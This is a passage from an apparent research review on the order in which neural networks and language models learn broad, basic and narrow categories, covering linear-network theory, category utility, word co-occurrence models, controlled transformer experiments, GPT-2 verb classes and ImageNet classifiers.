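Let *b* = 1, *m* = 6 and *n* = 1. A basic category like chair then has seven properties and each of its subordinates has eight, close to the averages Rosch and colleagues found for furniture. The dalmatian shares eight properties with itself, seven with the poodle, one with each fish and none with any vehicle. The squared strengths are 8 + 7 + 1 + 1 = 17 for the superordinate split, 8 + 7 − 2 = 13 for the basic splits and 8 − 7 = 1 for the subordinate splits.

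With a starting strength of 0.001, the half-way times are about 1.0τ for the superordinate split, 1.1τ for the basic splits and 3.5τ for the subordinate splits. The network learns the superordinate split only slightly before the basic ones, but takes about three times as long to learn the subordinate splits as the basic ones. For most of that time, it gives both the dalmatian and the poodle an even chance of having spots.

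Adding basic-level properties cannot make the basic splits come before the superordinate split. The squared strength of the superordinate split always exceeds that of the basic splits by 4*b*, because any property that belongs only to dogs also helps to separate animals from vehicles. If *m* rises from 6 to 60, the superordinate split still comes first, by about 1.5% of the half-way time. If the members of each superordinate category share no properties, as Rosch and colleagues' students found for furniture, the two levels tie.

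A lead this small would be hard to detect in a real model. If the superordinate split in a Pythia model reached its half-way point at step 1,000, then by these figures the basic splits would reach theirs near step 1,125, but the next saved checkpoint is at step 2,000. Someone testing the checkpoints would probably conclude that the model had learned the superordinate and basic levels together and the subordinate level later.

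### A measure that favours the basic level

Category utility gives a different ranking of the same eight items. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, derived it from a guessing game in which one person has to guess the properties of an unseen thing. They assumed that people guess a property as often as it occurs. If half of all things have a property, the person guesses it half the time, and the chance that the thing has it and the person guesses it is a quarter. Learning the thing's category changes these odds. The category utility of a category *c* is the expected improvement, summed over all properties *f*:

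CU(*c*) = P(*c*) · Σ [P(*f* | *c*)² − P(*f*)²]

P(*c*) is the proportion of all things that are in the category, P(*f*) is the proportion of all things that have the property, and P(*f* | *c*) is the proportion of the category's members that have it. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, used newspapers as an example. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. The picture then adds 1/3 × (0.9² − 0.6²) = 0.15 to the utility of the category tabloid. Black ink adds nothing, because every newspaper uses it.

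The formula therefore gives higher scores to categories that are both common and informative. The average scores for the eight items, counting only the properties a thing has, are as follows.

| Level | Squared strength of split | Half-way time | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 17 | 1.0τ | 1.06 |
| Basic | 13 | 1.1τ | 1.34 |
| Subordinate | 1 | 3.5τ | 0.73 |

The basic level has the highest category utility, yet the network learns the superordinate split first. The two columns differ because learning time depends on the strength of a single split, whereas category utility adds up the contributions of all splits down to a given level. Anyone who knows that something is a dog also knows that it is an animal, so the total for the basic level includes the superordinate split and both basic splits: 17 + 13 + 13 = 43. Dividing by the eight items and then by the four basic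 categories gives 1.34. The four subordinate splits add only 4 to the total, which is then divided by eight categories instead of four.

Category utility has predicted fairly well which level people find easiest to use. In an experiment by Joachim Hoffmann and Michael Ziessler, people learned three artificial hierarchies, each designed to favour a different level. Gluck and Corter's score for individual categories matched the order of people's reaction times, except for a tie between two levels in one hierarchy. Cue validity predicted that the broadest level would be easiest in all three. In another experiment, people learned categories of made-up tools and confirmed membership fastest at the middle level, where category utility was also highest. They took 678 milliseconds at that level, compared with 723 at the narrow level and 879 at the broad one.

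How well the formula identifies basic categories among natural ones depends on what the categories are compared with. Corter and Gluck applied it to attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, and it correctly identified all nine basic categories. But they had treated each superordinate as the whole population, which forces its score to zero. When they added an invented contrasting superordinate, the formula identified five of the nine but ranked fruit above apple, peach and grapes. They noted that the invented contrast probably made fruit look too distinctive, because it shared no properties with fruit.

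Corter and Gluck did not offer category utility as a theory of learning, and thought it naive to expect any such measure to predict the order of learning in every situation. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) comes closer to one by proposing that people learn the categories that carry the most information about the features of their experiences. A learner that searched for such categories might well start at the middle level of the hierarchy. Gradient descent does not choose among whole sets of categories in this way, so a high category utility for "dog" is not by itself a reason to expect a language model to learn dogs before animals.

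### What could put the basic level first

Saxe and colleagues identified strong opposition between neighbouring basic categories as one condition under which the basic level is learned first. In the eight-item table, a property is either present or absent, and things with nothing in common have an overlap of zero. Suppose instead that some properties take opposite values for dogs and fish, such as +1 for warm-blooded and −1 for cold-blooded, and do not apply to vehicles. Two such properties would raise the squared strength of the dog–fish split from 13 to 21, above the animal–vehicle split, which would stay at 17. Dogs would then have less in common with fish than with cars. Rogers and McClelland came close to this condition in simulations where birds were no more like fish than like trees, and their network learned basic names fastest.

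Properties that cut across the tree can have a similar effect. Suppose dogs and cars share two properties because they are found on land, and fish and boats share two because they are found in water. The split between land and water then has a squared strength of 21, and the network learns it before the split between animals and vehicles. A researcher who tested only dogs against fish and animals against vehicles would report a basic-first order. But the network would be using the land-water split to separate dogs from fish, and would not yet have learned what is special about dogs. The researcher could detect this by checking whether a probe trained on dogs and fish also separates cars from boats.

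Adding one property can reorganize the finer categories. Saxe and colleagues added "brightly coloured" to the canary and the rose in their four-item table. The two strongest modes stayed much the same, but the finer ones now grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's properties had not changed.

The exact solution assumes that all items are equally common. This is perhaps the assumption least likely to hold for a language model, because some words are far more common than others. Even when frequencies differ, the equations show which patterns grow fastest while the weights are small. Suppose dogs appear three times as often as each of the other items. The strongest mode then has a strength of 11.6 and is almost entirely about dogs, with fish contributing about a twentieth as much. The mode for vehicles as a group has a strength of 4.1. The network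 would therefore pick out dogs well before it could tell fish from cars, so the basic category would come first for dogs but not for fish.

The frequency of properties has a more limited effect. People seldom write that a dalmatian breathes, so the properties animals share may be underrepresented in text. In the balanced tree, this is equivalent to making *b* smaller, which narrows the lead of superordinate categories but cannot reverse it.

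A network can learn names in a different order from the splits. Suppose a dalmatian's label in the training data is "dog" 60% of the time and "animal" 10% of the time, and a salmon's is "fish" 60% of the time and "animal" 10% of the time. When the network has learned to separate animals from vehicles but not dogs from fish, it gives every animal the average of these targets, which is 30% for "dog", 30% for "fish" and 10% for "animal". The first names it produces are therefore basic-level, although it has learned only the superordinate distinction. It would be as likely to call a salmon a dog as a fish, much like the children who call every medium-sized animal a dog.

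### What the linear model leaves out

The prediction of separate stages is weakest for the superordinate and basic levels, the pair that matters most here. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that networks usually learn modes from strongest to weakest, but it includes a case in which the modes start out independent and this sequence still fails. It also shows that when two singular values are close, the network's layers may not align with each mode separately. In the eight-item example, the superordinate and basic strengths are close, at 4.1 and 3.6, so a real network might learn a mixture of the two distinctions instead of one and then the other.

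The order also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into changes in the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer used to train some language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts each update so that strong and weak modes grow at the same speed. In a simplified version of Muon, the time needed to fully learn a mode is proportional to the square root of its strength, so the weakest modes finish first. In the eight-item example, the subordinate splits would take about half as long to learn as the superordinate split.

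Such a network would not necessarily recognize dalmatians before animals. All the modes have the same absolute strength until the weakest is complete, so a probe might detect every level at once. If onset is defined as reaching half of the final value, the subordinate level would come first. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in a nonlinear network trained on images of handwritten digits, each with a pixel that also indicated the correct answer. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with gradient descent than with Muon. Adam, long the default optimizer, is neither plain gradient descent nor Muon, so the two theoretical results do not establish what order it produces.

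Real data are also noisy, and a small category may be too faint to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues studied categories hidden in a large table of otherwise random properties. They found that a single quantity, which they called coherence, determines whether the network recovers a category:

coherence = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] · (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties)

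Here *p* is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and *q* is the chance of any property elsewhere in the table. The network does not learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, just above the threshold. A category with 20 of each has a coherence of about 0.32. A model may therefore never learn a narrow category like dalmatian, rather than just learn it late, if the data contain too few consistent facts about it.

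The formulas also assume that learning starts from almost nothing, so they don't cover a rare word that first appears late in training. Saxe and colleagues treated that case separately by adding a new item to a trained network and adjusting only that item's weights. If the network learns that a "blick" can move, it also gives the blick other properties that tend to go with moving. Similarly, a language model that already separates dogs from fish might place a new breed among the dogs after a few sentences. It would then assign the word to its superordinate and basic categories at almost the same time, even if it had originally learned those categories in sequence.

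The same mechanism yields a test that does not rely on names. When the network learns a new fact about one item, such as a pine, it extends the fact to items with similar internal patterns. Early in training it extends the fact to many items, and later only to closely related ones. Researchers could teach successive checkpoints of a language model an invented fact about dalmatians and measure how much each checkpoint extends it to poodles, fish and cars.

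A linear network cannot represent context, so it cannot treat "dog" differently in "hot dog" and "guard dog". It also predicts each property separately, whereas a language model divides probability among the possible next words. The training data differ even more. Saxe and colleagues' network learns from a list of each thing's true properties, whereas a language model sees only which words appear near which others. Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that earlier theories of hierarchy in supervised learning, where the network is given the correct outputs, do not carry over to models that learn from text alone. For those models, a coarse-to-fine order would have to come from word statistics.

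## Theory of learning from word co-occurrence

If a coarse-to-fine order comes from word statistics, those statistics must lead a model to treat "dog" and "salmon" as similar before it distinguishes them. But "salmon" tends to appear near "river" and "grilled", while "dog" tends to appear near "walk" and "barked". A theory of learning from text has to explain why how often words appear near each other would reflect a hierarchy of categories.

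A theory of learning from word co-occurrence exists for word2vec, a 2013 method that is much simpler than a language model. Word2vec represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector. Training makes the vectors of words that appear near each other more similar and pushes apart the vectors of words paired at random. The method ignores word order and gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence. What it learns depends only on how often words occur together, so researchers can calculate the outcome.

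### From text to a table

Nava and Wyart describe the statistics of a text with a table that has a row and a column for every word. The entry for words *i* and *j* is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that two nearby words are *i* and *j*. *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, so *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would occur together by chance. The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as expected by chance, and 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often as that. It lies between −2 and 2. Because the formula compares each pair's co-occurrence with chance, common words do not get high scores just because they are common.

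The theory assumes that, on average, an entry depends only on the number of WordNet links between the two words and falls as that number grows. Nava and Wyart checked this using English Wikipedia. They kept only nouns that appear in WordNet, counted pairs up to 16 nouns apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The average entry fell roughly exponentially with distance, following the curve

*f*(*d*) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235*d*)

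where *d* is the number of links. On this curve, words one link apart, such as "bird" and "animal", occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. At two links the figure is about 1.2 times, and at four links it is only 1.01 times. The text does reflect the taxonomy, but the signal almost disappears within a few links.

These are averages over a simplified WordNet. Nava and Wyart gave every word a single parent and left out ambiguous words. Because they wanted to test the theory on Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, they also left out words that its tokenizer splits into several tokens. Rare words are more likely to be split, so this step probably removed many subordinate names. When they removed a word, they linked the words below it to the nearest remaining word above, so one link can skip several WordNet levels.

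### Why broad splits are stronger

The table has the same words along both sides, so its modes are simpler than those of a table of things and properties. Each mode is a single pattern of weights across the words, called an eigenvector, and its strength is called an eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart proved that in a regular tree, the eigenvectors, ordered from strongest to weakest, separate broad branches before narrow ones.

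The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that "animal" has two branches, "bird" and "fish", each with the same number of words below it. Swapping the branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, so it also leaves the table unchanged. If a pattern is positive for birds and negative for fish, the contributions of matching words in the two branches cancel at any word outside the animal branch, such as "oak", because that word is equally far from both. The eigenvectors can therefore be sorted into those that give the same weight to all words at the same depth and those that each contrast the branches below one particular word.

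The strength of a split depends on how many levels of words lie below it. Nava and Wyart calculated it using a smaller table with one row and one column for each of those levels. The small table for a split with two levels below it contains the table for a split with one level in its top left corner. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric table never lowers its largest eigenvalue, so a broad split is at least as strong as any narrower split beneath it.

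This ordering requires co-occurrence to depend only on distance, but not necessarily to fall as distance grows. When co-occurrence does fall with distance, the strongest pattern for each split is always positive for all of one branch and negative for all of the other.

Every link counts the same in this argument, so a basic-level word like "dog" has no advantage over "animal" or "dalmatian". If text does favour the basic level, it must depart from the assumption in some way. For example, the words that appear near "dog" and "cat" may differ more than the distance between the two in WordNet would suggest.

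### The organism tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theorem with seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The calculation below uses their formulas and fitted curve but is not from their paper.

The split between birds and fish gives "bird" a weight of 1, "fish" a weight of −1 and every other word 0. "Bird" is zero links from itself and two from "fish", so the table multiplies the pattern by *f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, which is the split's eigenvalue. The split between flowers and trees has the same eigenvalue by symmetry.

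For the split between plants and animals, give "plant" a weight of *p* and both "flower" and "tree" a weight of *q*. The three animal words get the same weights with a minus sign, and "organism" gets 0. Multiplying this pattern by the table gives new weights:

- 1.80*p* + 1.05*q* for "plant"
- 0.52*p* + 2.11*q* for "flower" and "tree"

The pattern is an eigenvector if both weights grow by the same factor. This happens when *p* is 0.45 and *q* is 0.39, and the factor is 2.71. The order is thus coarse-to-fine, but the plant–animal split is only about one and a half times as strong as the splits below it.

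The strongest pattern, with an eigenvalue of 3.47, gives every word a positive weight, so it does not separate them into groups. Another pattern, with an eigenvalue of 1.73, mainly contrasts "organism" with the four narrowest words. This contrast between general and specific words is almost as strong as the split between birds and fish, so a model could learn that "organism" is a different sort of word from "fish" at about the same time as it learns to tell fish from birds.

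Adding a third level of categories strengthens the broader splits. If each of the four narrowest words has two kinds below it, such as "robin" and "sparrow" below "bird", the tree has 15 words. The plant–animal split rises to 3.36 and the bird–fish split to 2.71, while the new robin–sparrow split has the bird–fish split's old value of 1.80. Broad categories gain strength from the narrower words below them, so in WordNet, where some branches are much deeper than others, a broad category with few named kinds could have a weaker split than a narrower category with many. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their exact result does not cover such irregular trees.

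Random variation between word pairs can also make the order less clear. Small variations leave a pattern largely intact if its eigenvalue is far from the others, but they can mix patterns whose eigenvalues are close. In the 15-word tree, the superordinate split is only about a quarter stronger than the basic one, so these two levels are more likely to mix than the basic and subordinate levels.

### Tests on word vectors

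To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from their simplified WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top word. Only 21 words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough words below them. For each tree, they compared the strongest patterns in the actual word vectors with those predicted by the fitted curve. The comparison gives 1 if the two sets span the same space, and *k*/15 on average if *k* patterns are chosen at random.

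They tested two kinds of vector. The word2vec-style vectors were computed directly from the co-occurrence table, without training. The others were Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Both kinds matched the predictions much better than vectors assigned to the wrong words did. They also matched better than a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions. With trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and most still did better than the stricter control.

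The result for Gemma is the more surprising one because the theory doesn't guarantee that a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, would arrange its words this way. However, the match was much weaker for activations in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Those layers may still represent the hierarchy in another form. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps from the middle-layer activations for an item, such as Tokyo, to those for its parent category. On branches not used in the fitting, the maps identified the right parent 74% to 84% of the time across four models, compared with less than 2% when the parent labels were shuffled. The test included only relations that the models already answered correctly.

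The co-occurrence theory also offers a different explanation for a well-known finding about Gemma. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued that a model represents a concept such as "is an animal" as a direction among its vectors. Using 957 WordNet concepts, they found that hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal, in the sense that the vector for "bird" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. This arrangement would be useful because a change along the refinement could turn a bird into a fish without making it any less an animal.

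Nava and Wyart applied the same analysis to artificial vectors built only from their fitted curve. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, and the pattern broke down when they replaced each parent with a random concept. Orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not exist. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, adds theoretical arguments. The method of estimating the vectors may also contribute to the orthogonality, because the words used to estimate "bird" are among those used to estimate "animal", whereas a random parent would usually share no words with "bird".

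None of these tests involved checkpoints. "Animal" and "bird" could end up in the same arrangement whichever the model had learned first.

### From strength to time

A strong pattern in the co-occurrence table is not necessarily learned early in training. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, established the connection between a pattern's strength and when it is learned for a simplified version of word2vec. They used one vector per word instead of the usual two, replaced the training objective with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are small, and weighted word pairs so that errors on common and rare pairs count equally. Training then amounts to adjusting the vectors until their inner products, a measure of similarity, match the table as closely as possible.

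If the vectors start close to zero, the model learns the table's eigenvectors one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each follows an S-shaped curve like the one Saxe and colleagues derived for their linear network. A pattern with eigenvalue *λ* and a small starting strength *s*² is about half learned at time

(1/*λ*) · ln(*λ*/*s*²)

With a starting strength of 0.001, this formula gives the following times for the 15-word tree.

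| Split | Level | Eigenvalue | Half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from animals | Superordinate | 3.36 | 2.4 |
| Birds from fish | Basic | 2.71 | 2.9 |
| Robins from sparrows | Subordinate | 1.80 | 4.2 |

The basic split takes about 20% longer to learn than the superordinate split, and the subordinate split takes about 70% longer than the superordinate. If a Pythia model were halfway through learning the superordinate split at step 1,000, as in the eight-item example, it would be halfway through learning the subordinate split by about step 1,700, before the next checkpoint.

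Karkada and colleagues trained both their simplified model and ordinary word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The simplified model behaved as predicted even with training settings that broke some of the theory's assumptions. It completed 65% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68% for word2vec. Word2vec learned similar patterns in a similar order, but the periods in which it learned them overlapped somewhat. The connection between a pattern's strength and when it is learned therefore seems secure for models of this type.

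Applying the formula to categories is harder, because it concerns patterns across the whole vocabulary. The times in the table above would be right only for a model trained on just those 15 words. In Karkada and colleagues' experiment, the strongest patterns across 10,000 words were common Wikipedia topics. The strongest was closest to people's names, the second to words about government and the third to words about places. None of the examples they listed showed a split between animals and other things.

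A distinction such as plant versus animal may therefore build up from several patterns learned at different times. Karkada and colleagues found this for other contrasts, such as "went" versus "going", which was spread over a handful of strong patterns, many of them related to history or change over time. Weaker patterns learned later added mostly noise.

Topics could even lead a model to learn basic categories before superordinate ones, much as the land–water split did in the eight-item example. A pattern about the sea might separate fish from dogs before the model learns any pattern that separates animals from vehicles. Wikipedia has plenty of text on such topics. One of the stronger patterns in word2vec was closest to military words, including "naval" and "artillery".

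### Predicting the next word

Language models differ from word2vec in their task and architecture. Nava and Wyart say that extending their theory to transformer training is an open challenge, and they leave out ambiguous words, whose meaning depends on context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyze the task of next-token prediction but simplify the architecture. They assume that training can adjust the vector for each context freely, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the words in the context.

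The theory uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, such as "she fed the". An entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training text, however many times, and 0 if it never does. The average of each column is then subtracted from its entries.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that broader concepts have larger singular values in this table, and that the time a model takes to learn a concept is inversely proportional to the concept's singular value. They prove the second claim only for squared error. For cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models use, the evidence is a simulation in which the strongest patterns also grew first.

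They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as "hunts in groups" and subjects such as "dog", "trout" and "tulip". By the 20th pass through the data, the model distinguished general animal attributes from general plant attributes. It learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes. This shows that a coarse-to-fine order can occur in a transformer that predicts words. But the sentences are a table of properties written out in English, so the experiment is closer to Saxe and colleagues' set-up than to learning from ordinary text.

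The results from ordinary text mostly concern grammar. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 10,000 short contexts and a vocabulary of 1,000 words from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Individual patterns in the resulting table were hard to interpret, but combinations of them identified groups of words. The two strongest patterns together identified verbs, the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated forms ending in "-ing". They also found groups such as prepositions and names. A similar analysis of Wikipedia text found months, numbers and units.

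This order is coarse-to-fine, but it ranks patterns by strength, not by when a model learned them, and its categories are grammatical, such as verbs and past-tense verbs, rather than semantic, such as animals and dogs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute the focus on grammar to the small sample and short contexts. The way they built the table probably contributes too. After "she saw the", the next word could be "dog", "dalmatian", "animal" or "hatchback" but is very unlikely to be "went", so short contexts separate nouns from verbs much more clearly than animals from vehicles.

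Their analysis also shows how word frequency could change the order. In one case that they solve exactly, each context has only one correct answer, and half of the possible answers are *R* times as common as the rest. The singular values are then:

- √*R* for distinctions among common answers
- √((*R* + 1)/2) for the distinction between common and rare answers
- 1 for distinctions among rare answers

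If *R* is 10, these are about 3.2, 2.3 and 1. An image classifier trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each common class and 10 of each rare one, learned the distinctions in roughly this order.

Suppose that "dog", "cat" and "car" are common answers and "dalmatian" and "poodle" are rare. A model would learn to tell dogs from cats as early as it learned to tell dogs from cars, and would learn to tell dalmatians from poodles much later. It would therefore learn subordinate distinctions last, but would learn superordinate distinctions no earlier than basic ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also showed that giving rare examples more weight can make a model learn every distinction at the same time.

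Nava and Wyart's table largely removes the effect of word frequency by comparing how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance, and Karkada and colleagues' weighting has a similar purpose. Standard language-model training makes no such correction. A model that reads "dog" far more often than "dalmatian" is therefore influenced by both frequency and co-occurrence, but the theory describes only the effect of co-occurrence.

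## Controlled training experiments

Frequency and co-occurrence are hard to separate in ordinary text, but researchers can control both by writing the training data themselves. They then know which categories the data contain, and can follow a network from its first training step to see which categories it learns first.

### A transformer trained on 92 sentences

Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience* (2025), tested whether Saxe and colleagues' theory of linear networks also describes a transformer. They turned the facts from an older simulation into 92 short sentences such as "robin can fly". Each sentence combines one of eight plants and animals (two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers) with one of four relations, such as "can" or "has", and one of 36 completions. The students Rosch and colleagues tested treated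 bird, fish and tree as basic-level categories, so the data include all three levels, such as plant, tree and oak.

The network had one layer and one attention head, the component that lets earlier words influence a prediction. It had to predict the last word of each sentence, but it could not do this perfectly because "robin can" is correctly completed by "grow", "move" or "fly". Across all 92 sentences, the best possible predictions still leave about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely words.

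At first the network learned only which words tend to follow each relation, regardless of the plant or animal. After "can", for example, it gave "grow" a higher probability than "sing", because more things in the data can grow. Its predictions for a robin and an oak were much the same, and about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. It then began to use the name of the plant or animal, separating plants from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine.

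Jones and McClelland explain the two phases by the routes information takes through the network. The relation comes immediately before the missing word and affects the prediction through only two sets of weights. The name of the plant or animal passes through four, including the attention head's. The order within the second phase follows from the data, since the stronger modes emerged first, as they do in a linear network. One mode captured a contrast between red and yellow in three of the four pairs instead of following the taxonomy, and it was slightly stronger than the mode separating the oak from the pine.

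The network also made a mistake that the theory predicts. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. The probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose while the network was learning what plants have in common, then fell once it began to distinguish the pine from the oak. Temporary errors like this are useful evidence of a coarse-to-fine order because they are visible in the model's predictions without a probe.

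This is a complete three-level sequence in a transformer that predicts words, but the training text is still a list of true properties. The network also never had to work out which earlier word was relevant, as it would in "the robin in the tree has wings". Similarities among its vectors for the eight words correlated with those in ten large pretrained models at 0.73 on average. Its final arrangement is therefore fairly realistic, but the correlation does not show that the large models reached theirs in the same order.

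### Nested word classes

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used an invented language whose words have no meanings. Every sentence contains a word from each of four 40-word classes, M, N, P and Q, in that order. P and Q are divided into halves of 20 words and quarters of ten, and a word from one quarter of P can be followed only by a word from the matching quarter of Q. A network that has learned only the broad classes would therefore predict any of the 40 Q words after a P word, whereas one that has learned the quarters would predict only the ten in the matching quarter.

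Wang and colleagues trained a very small transformer for 150,000 steps and saved it every 1,000. Plots of its word vectors showed P and Q as separate groups by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

They then trained 100 more networks and measured the total probability that each gave to all Q words, to the correct half of them and to the correct quarter. On average, the total for Q approached 1 first and the total for the quarter last. The same order appeared when they rearranged the classes within the sentence.

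The second measure is biased towards the broad class, because the correct quarter is part of Q and the total for Q can never be lower than the total for the quarter. If a network learned the quarter first, all the totals would rise together. The measure can therefore distinguish a coarse-to-fine order from one in which all levels emerge together, but it cannot detect a fine-to-coarse order.

A snapshot from step 15,000 is more convincing evidence that the network learned the broad class before the narrower ones. After a P word that only ten Q words can follow, the 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 Q words, but the four quarters were mixed together, with some words that never occur in that position ranked above words that do.

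The broad classes in this language are more like nouns and verbs than animals and vehicles, because they occupy different places in a sentence. The coarse-to-fine order may therefore reflect grammar more than meaning, like the patterns Zhao and Thrampoulidis found in TinyStories. The network also represented each word with only four numbers, and a larger network might learn the levels closer together in time.

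### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested whether GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, learns how a class of verbs behaves before it learns how individual verbs behave. They used 450 checkpoints that another group had saved during 400,000 steps of training on web pages, so they controlled the test but not the training data.

They chose four classes of verbs that call for different kinds of noun after "to the" or "with the".

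| Verb class | Examples | Number of verbs | Expected noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | give, sell, grant | 35 | A recipient, after "to the" |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | 36 | A destination, after "to the" |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | 16 | The other participant, after "with the" |
| Spray–load | spray, load, smear | 16 | A substance, after "with the" |

For each verb, Jian and Manning took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them off after "to the" or "with the", and averaged the model's predictions for the next token. They then compared the averages for pairs of verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For distributions *A* and *B* it is

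*D*(*A*, *B*) = ½ Σ *A*(*x*) log₂[*A*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *B*(*x*) log₂[*B*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

where *M* is the average of *A* and *B*, and the sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

Suppose only "family" and "airport" could come next. The invented figures below show the values the measure would take if a model learned the classes first.

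| What the model has learned | "Family" after "give" | "Family" after "sell" | "Family" after "walk" | Divergence of "give" and "sell" | Divergence of "give" and "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about verbs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The two classes | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Individual verbs as well | 80% | 70% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.28 |

If a model learned each verb separately, "give" and "sell" would instead move apart early, and for a while they might be no more alike than "give" and "walk".

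In GPT-2, differences between verb classes emerged no later than differences within them. Dative verbs diverged from motion verbs 50 steps before verbs within either class began to diverge from each other. For reciprocal and spray–load verbs, both kinds of divergence began together. The difference between classes peaked at about step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and about step 1,000 for reciprocal and spray–load verbs, while verbs within each class continued to diverge until the end of training. Runs with three random seeds showed the same pattern.

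Jian and Manning also checked what learning from individual examples would look like in the same kind of text. To imitate training, they counted the words near each verb in increasing amounts of text. In these counts, dative verbs first diverged in idiosyncratic ways and became more alike only with more text. The early class differences in GPT-2 therefore do not simply reflect which words appeared near each verb.

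The 50-step lead may partly result from how Jian and Manning measured the differences. They identified differences between classes with a statistical test that compares many pairs of verbs, but identified differences within a class from a rise in the average divergence. The test may detect a small change sooner. The finding that differences within a class never appeared first is more secure.

The model might also have separated some classes without learning much about the verbs. A dative sentence usually has an object before "to the", as in "gave burritos to the", while a motion sentence often has none, as in "goes to the". A model could use that difference much as toddlers use legs and wheels to tell animals from vehicles.

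In a second experiment, Jian and Manning tested whether the model distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that do not, and whether it recognized relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to". In each case, it treated verbs of the same type alike as soon as its predictions began to change. The object distinction appeared before step 100, the four verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses close to step 1,000 or later. The model learned relative clauses at different times for different verbs, with a median onset of step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs. It therefore generalized within each of these two classes well before it generalized across both.

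These results are evidence against the idea that models learn specific items before categories, at least for verbs. They are weak evidence about the order in which models learn "animal", "dog" and "dalmatian", because verb classes are not a taxonomy of objects and the main comparison has only two levels, the class and the individual verb.

### Broad and narrow classes of images

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) ran a larger test with real objects in *Hypernym Bias*. They trained several image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes taken from WordNet. The networks learned from these 1,000 labels only, with no broader ones. The researchers then grouped the classes into 522 kinds of artifact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others. If a network mistook a tabby for a terrier, they counted the answer as wrong among the 1,000 classes but right at the broad level, since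 both are animals.

Broad answers are easier to get right by luck. With groups of these sizes, random guesses would be correct about 44% of the time. To control for this, Malashin and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. A correct narrow answer is always correct in either grouping, so the random groups also control for the nesting problem in Wang and colleagues' measure.

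The experiment measured how many epochs, or passes through the training images, a network needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, needed 6 epochs for the WordNet groups and 64 for the random groups. It eventually identified 97.7% of images correctly at the broad level and 79% among the 1,000 classes. With a correction for guessing, accuracy on the random groups rose at the same rate as accuracy on the 1,000 classes, so comparing the WordNet groups with the random groups is a fair test of broad against narrow categories.

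The lead shrank as the groups became narrower. For animal photographs alone, ResNet-50 needed the following numbers of epochs.

| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
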